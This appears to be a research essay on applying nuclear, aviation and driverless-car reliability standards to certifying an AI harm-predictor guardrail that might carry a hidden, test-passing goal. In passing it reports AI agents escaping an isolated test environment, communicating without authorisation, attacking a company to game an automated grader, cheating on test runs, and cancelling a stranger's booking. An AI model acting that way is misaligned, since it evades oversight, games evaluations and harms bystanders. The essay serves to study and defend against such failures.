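Operators can get below 10⁻⁴ failures per demand only by adding another system of a different kind. At Sizewell B, the overall requirement was one failure in 10 million demands, typically made up of 10⁻³ for the main protection system and 10⁻⁴ for the backup. The justification relied on the backup being simple hardware. ONR says that how to demonstrate that two complex computer systems fail independently remains an open question, despite significant research. Where a plant needs more reliability than one computer system can provide, ONR currently expects the second system to be simple hardware.

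ONR also limits the credit an operator can claim for using several low-integrity computer systems to reduce the same risk. The combined claim should be no better than a reduction by a factor of about ten. Under a rule like this, an AI company with three monitoring models that each missed 10% of dangerous actions could claim a combined miss rate of only about 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000.

#### Novel technology

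For complex or novel control systems, whose behaviour engineers can't predict from their parts, ONR lets the operator claim roughly the lowest failure rate that experience would already have contradicted if the true rate were higher. If a system ran for two years of commissioning without a failure, the operator can claim a rate of 0.5 failures a year.

This rule is three times more generous than the bound at 95% confidence, since a system with the failure rate it assigns would have a 37% chance of getting through the two years without failing. But it requires the operator to get most of the safety from other sources. By the same rule, a predictor with a million clean queries would be assigned a failure rate of one in a million per query.

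The operator can't improve the figure by averaging. ONR gives the example of a control system that has 100 different actions and fails once a year. It would be wrong to say that each action fails once in 100 years, because one "rogue" action might cause every failure. Similarly, a predictor's failures might be concentrated in one kind of question, the same problem the self-driving car had with snow. If 1% of a million clean queries were about biological experiments, ONR's rule would allow a claim of only one failure in 10,000 for such questions.

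### The levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. It defines four safety integrity levels, with separate scales for systems that act on demand and systems that run continuously. An annex, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives the failure-free history that existing software would need for each level.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands at 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours at 95% confidence |
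|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The required history corresponds to the strict end of each range. At Level 4, 300,000 demands is a large but feasible test, whereas 3 billion hours would take a single unit about 340,000 years. ONR expects a protection system to meet the standard's requirements for Level 4 before it gets credit for even 10⁻⁴, the weakest figure in that level's range.

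Aviation and IEC 61508 therefore differ on whether software should have a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor side with aviation, arguing that the statistics assume every run has the same chance of success, which often isn't true of real programs. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Another might run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then fail on 29 February 2020 because it can't handle a leap day.

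The counter matters less for a predictor that keeps nothing between queries, but the leap day still matters because the queries change with the world. Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies for an hour isn't the same as running one copy for a million hours. The two are equivalent for the software of a memoryless predictor, but a million copies tested this week get only this week's questions.

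The most relevant example may be the flight simulator hidden in Microsoft's Excel 97. It opened only after the user made a new worksheet, went to a particular range of cells, pressed Tab once, and clicked a certain icon while holding down two keys. Random testing would almost never find that sequence. Malicious programmers can hide harmful functions in the same way.

These objections are good reasons to distrust a quoted failure rate, but they don't refute the arithmetic behind it. If testers sample from the inputs the program will meet, in the states it will be in, the bound holds whatever causes the failures. The examples show that testers can rarely be sure they have sampled this way.

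### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an unusual case because much of the evidence for their safety comes from using them. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so at 95% confidence the cars would need

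3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

Commercial use has nearly covered that distance, which had looked out of reach for a test programme. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so this comparison is far more precise than one based on deaths would be. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would be only about enough to show that the cars were no more deadly than human drivers.

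The driving record also combines miles from different versions of the software, because driverless-car companies update it as they go. Daniels and Tudor insist that a software change restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. The miles are good evidence about a company's methods but somewhat weaker evidence about its current software.

A predictor could build up a record much faster than any car, and its owners could learn a lot from that record about ordinary mistakes. Measuring the failure rate in use works for cars because a crash is obvious, most crashes are survivable, and the public already accepts a certain rate of them from human drivers. None of this is true of a harm estimate that is slightly too low. If the failure that matters is a single disaster, the predictor's owners can't wait for enough failures to measure the rate.

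### What tests of a realistic size would show

Published experiments show roughly how many queries AI researchers can handle. Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, and Angell and colleagues studied 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. Neither group was looking for hidden goals in a predictor. A search for such goals that found no failures in 100, 1,000 or 7,725 queries would rule out failure rates above 3%, 0.3% or about 0.04% per query, respectively, at 95% confidence.

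The last of these would meet Level 2 of IEC 61508 for a system that acts on demand. It would fall short of the 30,000 demands needed for Level 3 and of what ONR expects before an operator claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

Current language models often fail some of their test runs. In peralice's small experiment, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about a third of ordinary runs. A few dozen runs are enough to find a problem that frequent, so bounds for rare events aren't needed. They would be useful for a predictor that had passed every test so far.

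Running the queries would probably cost less than having people review the answers. The next table assumes a hundredth of a cent per query, as before, and five minutes of a reviewer's time for each answer that software can't check.

| Clean queries | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Cost of running the queries | Reviewing every answer by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 10 cents | 2 working weeks |
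| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $3 | 15 working months |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | $300 | 125 working years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | $300,000 | 125,000 working years |

A long investigation in which the system works as an agent could cost a dollar or more per run, so 3 billion runs would cost billions of dollars. A predictor that returns one number shouldn't need such long runs. At a hundredth of a cent per run, even the largest test in the table costs less than many safety studies. Reviewing the results is infeasible unless software does nearly all of it.

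#### The guardrail as a protection system

The unit used in nuclear requirements suggests a better way to test the guardrail. Most actions that AI agents propose are harmless and easy for the guardrail to handle. Like a reactor's protection system, it faces a real demand only in dangerous cases.

Suppose a guardrail makes a trillion checks over its life and one in a million concerns a dangerous action, so it faces a million demands. To keep the chance of letting any of them through to 1%, it must fail on no more than one demand in 100 million. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 300 million tests without a failure, compared with the 300 trillion needed when testing on every kind of query.

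Testers would also know the right answer each time, because they would choose actions they knew to be dangerous. The predictor would pass if its harm estimate was above the threshold for blocking the action. This would avoid much of the difficulty of grading, since a low estimate would fail whether it came from a goal or an honest mistake.

The difficulty then is supplying the tests, because real dangerous actions would be rare. Testers would have to invent nearly all of the 300 million and make them varied and realistic. A predictor that could tell invented dangers from real ones might pass every test and still fail on real dangers. Testing one action at a time would also miss harm that builds up from many individually acceptable actions.

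This guardrail could meet the nuclear industry's limit and still fail far more often over its life than a reactor protection system, because it faces far more demands. At ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, it would let through about 100 dangerous actions. The reactor protection system in Bertolino and Strigini's example faces only about 60 demands, so the same limit leaves it with about a 0.6% chance of ever failing.

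### A failure rate is not a degree of certainty

People sometimes translate 10⁻⁹ per hour into "99.9999999% safe", and from there into 99.9999999% certainty that nothing is wrong. These are separate claims.

Two hypothetical predictors will each answer a trillion queries. Engineers know that the first has a hidden goal that corrupts one answer in a billion. They are 99.9999999% certain that the second has no goal that will ever affect an answer. On the next query, the chance of a corrupted answer is one in a billion for the first and at most that for the second. Over a trillion queries, the first will give about 1,000 corrupted answers, while the second still has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of giving any.

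The gap between the two kinds of claim is just as wide in aviation. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows a 10% chance of at least one failure over the fleet's 100 million flight hours. An assessor who was 90% confident that the software contained no fault of the relevant kind could accept the same 10% chance for the whole fleet, so the 10⁻⁹ limit is about as demanding over the fleet's life as that 90% confidence.

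For a single flight hour, 90% confidence might be nowhere near enough. If faulty software would fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure in the first hour would be

0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴,

which is 100,000 times the limit. Testing can fix this case quickly. Faulty software would have only a 6-in-a-million chance of surviving 12,000 clean hours, so after such a test the assessor's doubt would fall below one in a million, and the chance of failure in the next hour would fall below 10⁻⁹. The calculation needs only 12,000 hours instead of 3 billion because it assumes that the assessor already knows how often faulty software fails.

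Suppose instead that faulty software would fail once in 10 million hours. The chance of a failure in the first hour would then be 10⁻⁸, still ten times the limit, and 12,000 hours without a failure would hardly reduce it. An assessor who doesn't know which case applies has to allow for both.

Applying the hourly limit to a predictor also requires deciding what counts as an hour of use. If it is an hour of one copy answering a query every second, 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per query, and demonstrating that rate takes about 10¹³ clean queries, or 30 years at a billion a day. If it is an hour of the whole service at a billion queries a day, the limit falls to about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per query and the test takes about 340,000 years. Counting the whole service seems more appropriate for a hidden goal, because every copy of a predictor has the same weights and one trigger could corrupt all of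 them at once, whereas aircraft of the same type rarely fail at the same moment.

The aviation rule closest to requiring a level of certainty about a hidden condition is probably the limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of a latent failure. It applies to catastrophes that need two failures, one of which can go unnoticed for more than one flight. EASA also requires designers to show that further redundancy is impractical. Once the latent failure is present, the chance of the catastrophe must still be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

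Applied to a predictor, this would mean 99.9% confidence that it has no hidden goal, plus other protection that makes disaster unlikely if it does have one. 99.9% is much easier to discuss than nine nines, but it is still far above 94.7%, the highest confidence attainable in the earlier example because some goals would pass the tests.

### Whether these industries are the right yardstick

The aviation standard may be too lenient for the worst outcomes that worry Bengio and colleagues. Its top category covers the loss of one aircraft. Regulators based it on the existing rate of airline accidents and allowed a modest share of that rate. A 10% chance of a failure over the life of a fleet may be tolerable when the failure kills a few hundred people, but few would accept that chance for a failure that could disable the safeguards on very capable AI systems everywhere.

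The standard could also be too strict, depending on what the predictor replaces. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons already fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. Military aircraft often have weaker requirements than civil ones, since the most conservative design might expose the crew more to the enemy. Similarly, if companies are going to run AI agents anyway, a guardrail that catches most dangerous actions is better than none.

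That argument supports using an imperfect guardrail, but it doesn't justify claiming more for the guardrail than the evidence supports. It holds only if the agents would run even without the guardrail. If a company gives its agents more freedom because it trusts the guardrail, those agents should be compared with the more restricted ones it would otherwise have used.

Another difference is that the FAA can defend its numbers by pointing to decades of flights. Even so, it says that meeting the numerical limit isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Experience already indicates that AI systems can acquire goals nobody intended, so under the FAA's approach, a calculation that put the chance of a predictor having goals at one in a billion would not be enough.

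Most hardware in aircraft and reactors fails for reasons unrelated to whether it is being tested, so regulators can usually assume that a pump behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency. They have less experience with systems that might recognise a test, and a number borrowed from their rules does not account for that possibility.

The two industries' practices seem a more useful yardstick than their numbers. Neither regulator accepts a claim that complex software has a very low failure rate based on tests alone. Both industries also rely on the quality of the development process, independent examination, and backup systems that work differently. A developer whose whole case for a predictor was a long run of tests without a failure would be asking others to trust testing more than either industry ever has.

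The table compares the levels discussed above. Every entry in the final column except the last assumes that graders recognise every failure and that the tests match real use.

| Case | Level demanded | How people show it | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | What a predictor could claim from testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure on an airliner | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Failure analysis and fail-safe design, with development assurance for software | 3 billion hours | The same hourly rate for one copy, after 30 years of tests at a billion queries a day |
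| Computer-based reactor protection in the UK | 10⁻⁴ per demand at best | Good development practice and independent checks, with tests in support | 30,000 demands | The same rate per query, after a few seconds of running time |
| IEC 61508 Level 4, on demand | Down to 10⁻⁵ per demand | Prescribed techniques, or a long clean history | 300,000 demands | The same rate per query, within a minute |
| Driverless car as safe as human drivers | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Miles driven in use | 275 million miles | Nothing comparable, for lack of a human record to match |
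| Predictor advising on 10,000 questions, 1% chance of any failure | 10⁻⁶ per query | No established method | 3 million queries | The required rate, after a few minutes of running time |
| Predictor making a trillion checks, 1% chance of any failure | 10⁻¹⁴ per query | No established method | 300 trillion queries | About 10⁻¹¹ per query after a year at a billion a day |
| Belief that a predictor is goal-free | 99.9%, by analogy with latent failures; no unit of use | An argument about training, with tests in support | No number is enough if a test-passing goal is too probable beforehand | At most 94.7% in the earlier example |

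## What follows if near-certainty cannot be reached

A developer who cannot show with near-certainty that a predictor has no goals must still decide what to do with it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) restate the options from their 1993 article. People can deploy a system with limited confidence that it meets its requirements, decline to deploy it, or set a less strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regard setting a less strict requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

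If near-certainty cannot be reached, developers can ask less of the predictor, certify it on the basis of good practice, widen its use in steps, judge it against the alternatives, or keep it out of the highest-stakes tasks. They can also combine several responses.

### Ask less of the predictor

Engineers can design a plant or a vehicle so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear regulators encourage this by not crediting any computer-based protection system with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands. The developer of a predictor could adopt a similar cap, for example by letting nobody claim more than 95% confidence that the predictor has no goals, however good the tests and theory looked. Everything around the predictor would then have to be safe enough despite a one-in-20 chance that it has a goal.

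The cap also determines how much the other safeguards have to do. Suppose the chance that a hidden goal causes a disaster must stay below 1 in 10,000 over the predictor's working life. If the predictor has a goal, the chance that the other safeguards fail to prevent a disaster can then be at most

0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. That is demanding, but much easier to discuss than one in a million.

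Strigini (2025) recommends "backup claims" for a similar reason. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system fails on at most one mission in 10 million, but if they are wrong it might fail on one in 100. The most they can conclude about the next mission is that its chance of failure is below about

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

If separate evidence shows that the system fails on at most one mission in 10,000 even when the main claim is wrong, the total falls to about 10⁻⁵.

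Bengio now describes the predictor as one safeguard among several. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose surrounding an AI agent with software that limits its tools, permissions and network access. Before an important action, this software runs the predictor and other checks, and can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a human or switch to a safe fallback. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want developers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside.

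#### Two safeguards at one in 10,000

The guardrail in the previous section faced a million dangerous actions over its life. To keep the chance of missing any of them to 1%, it could miss no more than one in 100 million. Two safeguards that each miss one in 10,000 would together reach that rate if their failures were independent.

Now suppose that a share β of each safeguard's failures are common to both. The chance that both miss a dangerous action is then about

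β × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁸.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that both miss | Expected misses among a million dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.11 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |

If the two safeguards share just 1% of their failures, the pair fails a hundred times as often as two independent safeguards would. Reducing the other 99% of either safeguard's failures would then barely help. It is also hard to show by testing that the shared fraction, β, is small, because that again takes about 300 million clean tests.

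According to Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, studies of separately written programs suggest that combining them reduces dangerous failures by a factor of 100 at most, and a human intervening under stress may add only another factor of ten. If one program misses one action in 10,000, adding a second program and a human as safeguards would bring that to about one in 10 million.

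#### Whether simple safeguards can do the job

Two safeguards are less likely to fail together if one of them is simple and works quite differently from the other. But a simple safeguard can't judge a complicated proposal, and people want a very capable predictor for the proposals that nothing simpler can judge. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking a system that is mostly AI will probably take more AI.

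Simple safeguards that do not evaluate the proposal can still limit the damage. They can cap the size of a payment, disconnect a machine from the internet, or hold an action until two people approve it. These safeguards need separate evidence that they work, because a capable agent may look for ways around them, unlike a reactor, which does not try to defeat its backup shutdown system. Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the public internet from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that installed software packages.

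Organisations may also find it hard to keep to a cap. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B 20 years earlier. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because what people can justify depends on the system and the evidence. A 95% cap for predictors would therefore need its own justification, and developers should revise it if the evidence changes.

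### Certify good practice

Aviation regulators approve software on the basis of how people developed and checked it, without asking for a failure rate. This approach has a good record. Bishop supposes that testing can show only that each critical system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. If the true rate were that high and every such failure caused a crash, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year with 100 critical systems per airliner would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually around 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes, so the software was evidently far more reliable than testing could have shown.

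*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that this approach leaves the requirement undemonstrated. As they put it, a very low failure probability is required, but since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". If the safety analysis of the whole aircraft assumes a software failure rate that nobody has shown, then nobody has shown that the aircraft meets its own target either.

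The researchers who published the complaint still thought it was valid eighteen years later. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but it was now unclear whether the test equipment and whatever judged the results could be trusted. Users of the IEC 61508 standard still disagreed about what its recommended practices showed about a finished system's reliability. Nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

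Some readers used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the existing rules, saying regulators were right not to ask for a number that nobody could demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini would rather have assessors state how much confidence the evidence gives, and treat good practice as evidence that a system is fault-free, not as evidence for a particular failure rate.

A regulator could reply that good practice is the best available evidence, and that aviation would have no software if it had waited for a demonstration of safety. That reply is strong for aircraft, which have decades of safe flights behind them, but much weaker for predictors, because no method of training them has a comparable record. The requirement is also a weak point, as it was in the 737 MAX, because nobody can yet translate "no goals" into checks on a network.

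#### What AI safety frameworks accept

AI companies also rely mostly on practice and judgement. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of independent guards or defence in depth in any of the company or national safety frameworks they had examined, and they compared the frameworks' approach to the fox guarding the henhouse. The frameworks relied on weaker methods such as red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and on adjusting the model itself.

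They make an exception for "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal to verify a system against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. But they say it covers only three of the eight steps they list for engineering a critical system. The steps it leaves out include analysing the hazards and checking that the safety requirements address them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer had described capabilities that would trigger concern, such as substantial help with major cyberattacks. It had also promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level, without defining that level. It had no criteria for accepting risk from misalignment, the category that includes hidden goals.

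The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and does not fix a maximum probability of disaster. Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* is more specific and claims that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low.

The 2025 evaluation recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites proposals that adapt risk management from nuclear power and aviation to AI, but it finds little stable scientific consensus in the field and doesn't propose limits of its own.

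A numerical limit would give the developer of a predictor something definite to show. In the earlier example, the limit of 1 in 10,000 led to a requirement of 1 in 500 for the safeguards, which reviewers could then examine. Critics could object that people would invent numbers to meet the limit. Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect think assigning probabilities to design faults is infeasible and tempts people to delude themselves. They reply that those engineers also want better practices, and that deciding which practices are better requires asking which ones make accidents less likely. A poorly supported number is still dangerous, but reviewers can at least see the assumptions behind it.

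### Widen use in steps

For some systems, only real use can provide enough evidence. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem. Developers can resolve their uncertainty about a self-driving car only by deploying it at scale, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deploying it with high confidence. A natural solution is to start with a small deployment and expand it after each safe period.

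In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast the expansion can go. They start with some prior confidence that the system can never cause a mishap, then use conservative Bayesian inference to find how much longer it can run at an accepted level of risk. With a prior confidence of 92% and an accepted risk of 5%, the additional time is about five times as long as the system has already run safely. For example, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without a mishap can run for about ten more.

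A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, the total amount of operation grows with the square of time. After a time t without a mishap, the further time h that the allowance covers is given by

(t + h)² = 6t², so h = (√6 − 1) × t ≈ 1.45t.

One safe year then covers about the next year and a half. AI services can grow faster than that. If a predictor's total use doubles every six months, it reaches six times its current level after log₂ 6, or about 2.6, doublings, which take about 15 and a half months. At that growth rate, the allowance always covers about 15 and a half months, and a longer clean record doesn't extend it.

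The early period carries the most risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a system that assessors are 80% confident will fail on no more than one demand in 100,000. Under worst-case assumptions, the system has to complete about 1,000 demands without an accident before the assessors can conclude that the chance of an accident on the next demand is below 1 in 10,000.

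#### When failures are survivable

Staged use works best when people can survive a failure, find its cause and remove it. Bishop's 2013 paper gives a simple model of this. Suppose the software has N dangerous faults. Each failure has a probability a of causing an accident and a probability f of leading to a successful repair. If the whole fleet stops during each repair, the expected number of accidents over its lifetime is at most

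N × a / f.

With one fault, a = 0.001 and f = 0.1, the limit is 0.01 accidents. The failure rate doesn't appear in the formula, because a fault that causes frequent failures is found and repaired sooner. Bishop notes that early users could bear more risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument.

A hidden goal would worsen both probabilities. If the goal acts mainly when it can do serious harm, perhaps half of its failures would be disasters. If investigators still have a 10% chance of finding and removing the goal after each failure, the limit rises from 0.01 disasters to 5. If the first disaster is irreversible, investigators may have no chance to make a repair.

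#### When a goal waits

The calculations for staged use assume that the chance of a mishap stays the same from one use to the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out that this requires the system and the way people use it to remain unchanged. They think the method could cover the whole life of a vehicle with a limited task in a controlled place, such as a truck in a mine. For cars sold to the public, they recommend it only for the early period.

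Using a predictor for new tasks changes the questions it receives and what a hidden goal could achieve. Suppose a company first uses a predictor to check customer refunds and later uses it to check changes to an electricity grid. Distorting answers about refunds would not advance a goal concerning the grid, so such a goal might affect the predictor's answers only once it starts checking grid changes. Even a perfect record on refunds would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the predictor has that goal.

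People also have to notice failures when they happen. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI staff saw agents communicating without authorisation in late May 2026 but did not understand how serious it was. The tests continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The software can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the records show only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

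Interventions also leave a gap in the records. If a car brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Researchers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually by simulation. Guardrails have the same problem, because nobody sees whether a blocked action would have caused harm.

Staged use is still sensible for a predictor with a narrow task, steady conditions and failures that people can detect and reverse. The predictor's owners would learn a lot about its ordinary mistakes. But each move to more serious decisions needs its own justification, because the record from the previous stage may not apply.

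### Compare it with the alternatives

A predictor that might have a goal could still be safer than agents that certainly pursue goals. In the OpenAI incident, the agents shared over 70,000 messages and files. According to Lu and Bengio, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how an automated grader worked, so that answers they had obtained by a shortcut would look legitimate. Routine use can also go wrong, as when a man in Australia asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class and it cancelled another customer's place.

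Suppose that a company's agents, without a guardrail, have a 1% chance of causing severe harm in a year. A goal-free predictor would prevent 90% of that harm, and there is a 5.3% chance that the predictor has a test-passing goal, as in the earlier example. If a predictor with a goal is merely useless as a guardrail, the chance of severe harm becomes

0.947 × 0.001 + 0.053 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0015.

That is about a seventh of the risk without a guardrail, even though nobody is close to certain that the predictor is goal-free.

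A predictor with a goal might be worse than no predictor, though, because it could approve harmful actions and block the ones that would have prevented harm. If it raised the chance of severe harm above about 17%, the company would be better off without the guardrail. The benefit would also disappear if the company trusted the guardrail and gave its agents so much more freedom that severe harm became seven times as likely.

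Comparisons are also harder than they look. Littlewood and Strigini discuss replacing the alarm that warns a plant's operators of danger. Whether the new alarm is safer depends on how often it misses dangers or raises false alarms, how it presents its warnings, and how well the operators are trained. The comparison is easy only if the new alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one. Similarly, if a guardrail blocked too many harmless actions, staff might override it, which would reduce its benefit, and no test of the predictor would reveal this.

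Critics might add that almost anything looks acceptable compared with a dangerous enough alternative. The comparison can show that a guardrail reduces an existing risk, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Keep it out of the gravest tasks

The most cautious response is to refuse to rely on a predictor for the gravest decisions until a theory justifies the confidence that tests can't. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini questioned whether computers should be put in hazardous but reasonably safe environments at all. They recommended scepticism when a new computer would need extremely high reliability just to keep the environment as safe as it already was. When a computer would make the environment substantially better, they thought people should weigh its benefits against the modest reliability that anyone can demonstrate.

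Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that threats to humanity's existence would call for "massive assurance" even if their probability were low. But they believe such threats are remote, and they want policymakers to concentrate on the harms that fairly capable AI could cause soon. They consider aligning opaque models intractable and would put the effort into the system around the model.

Bengio and colleagues take the more extreme risks seriously and think that training can make a hidden goal unlikely. Their theory might eventually justify more confidence than tests can, but it would not be enough to settle a grave decision, because it does not cover deliberate misuse, dangers that the data failed to reveal, or mistakes that don't come from a hidden goal. For example, a predictor with no goals could still wrongly predict that a superintelligent agent would be safe to run.

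Waiting for a convincing theory is also risky. Nobody knows how long it would take, and other developers may go ahead with less safe systems in the meantime. A ban on grave uses could become permanent if nobody specified what would end it. Developers could avoid that by agreeing in advance on what the theory must establish, such as a bound on how common dangerous predictors are for one specific harm, and by having independent reviewers examine its assumptions.

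In the meantime, people could use the predictor where they don't have to trust its motives. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that conventional software can check the solutions to some tasks that require AI. For instance, if a predictor estimates that a line of argument will work and someone turns that argument into a formal proof, a proof checker can check the proof without relying on the predictor. People would still have to judge whether the theorem describes the real danger.

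### How the harm affects the choice

An expected-loss calculation shows when using the predictor is worth the risk. Suppose each year of use is worth 1 unit, so ten years are worth 10. Suppose also that there is a 5.3% chance that the predictor has a goal that the tests missed, and a 10% chance that such a goal would get past the other safeguards and cause serious harm. The chance of that harm is 0.53%.

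The developer could also wait three years for a better theory that would make a hidden goal ten times less likely. Waiting would reduce the benefit to 7 units and, if the safeguards are equally good, the chance of harm to 0.00053. The expected value is the benefit minus the product of the chance of harm and its size.

| Size of the harm, in years of benefit | Use now | Wait three years | Never use |
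|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −43 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −520 | −46 | 0 |

Using the predictor now is best for harms below about 630 units. Waiting is best for harms between about 630 and 13,000 units. Above that, the developer should not use the predictor even after the wait. Safeguards ten times as effective would raise both thresholds tenfold.

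The harm from a failure depends on how much of the damage people can reverse. If a failure would do 1,000 units of damage but people could quickly repair 90% of it, the loss would be only 100 units, and the developer should use the predictor now instead of waiting. If nobody could reverse the damage, the loss would be the full 1,000 units. People would also lose the chance to learn from the failure, and staged use depends on that learning.

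The units also don't show who gains and who loses. A company would receive much of the benefit of using a predictor early, while a disaster could harm people who had no part in the decision. If the company received all of the benefit but counted only a tenth of the harm as its own loss, it would use the predictor immediately for harms of up to about 6,300 units, ten times the threshold that applies when everyone's losses count.
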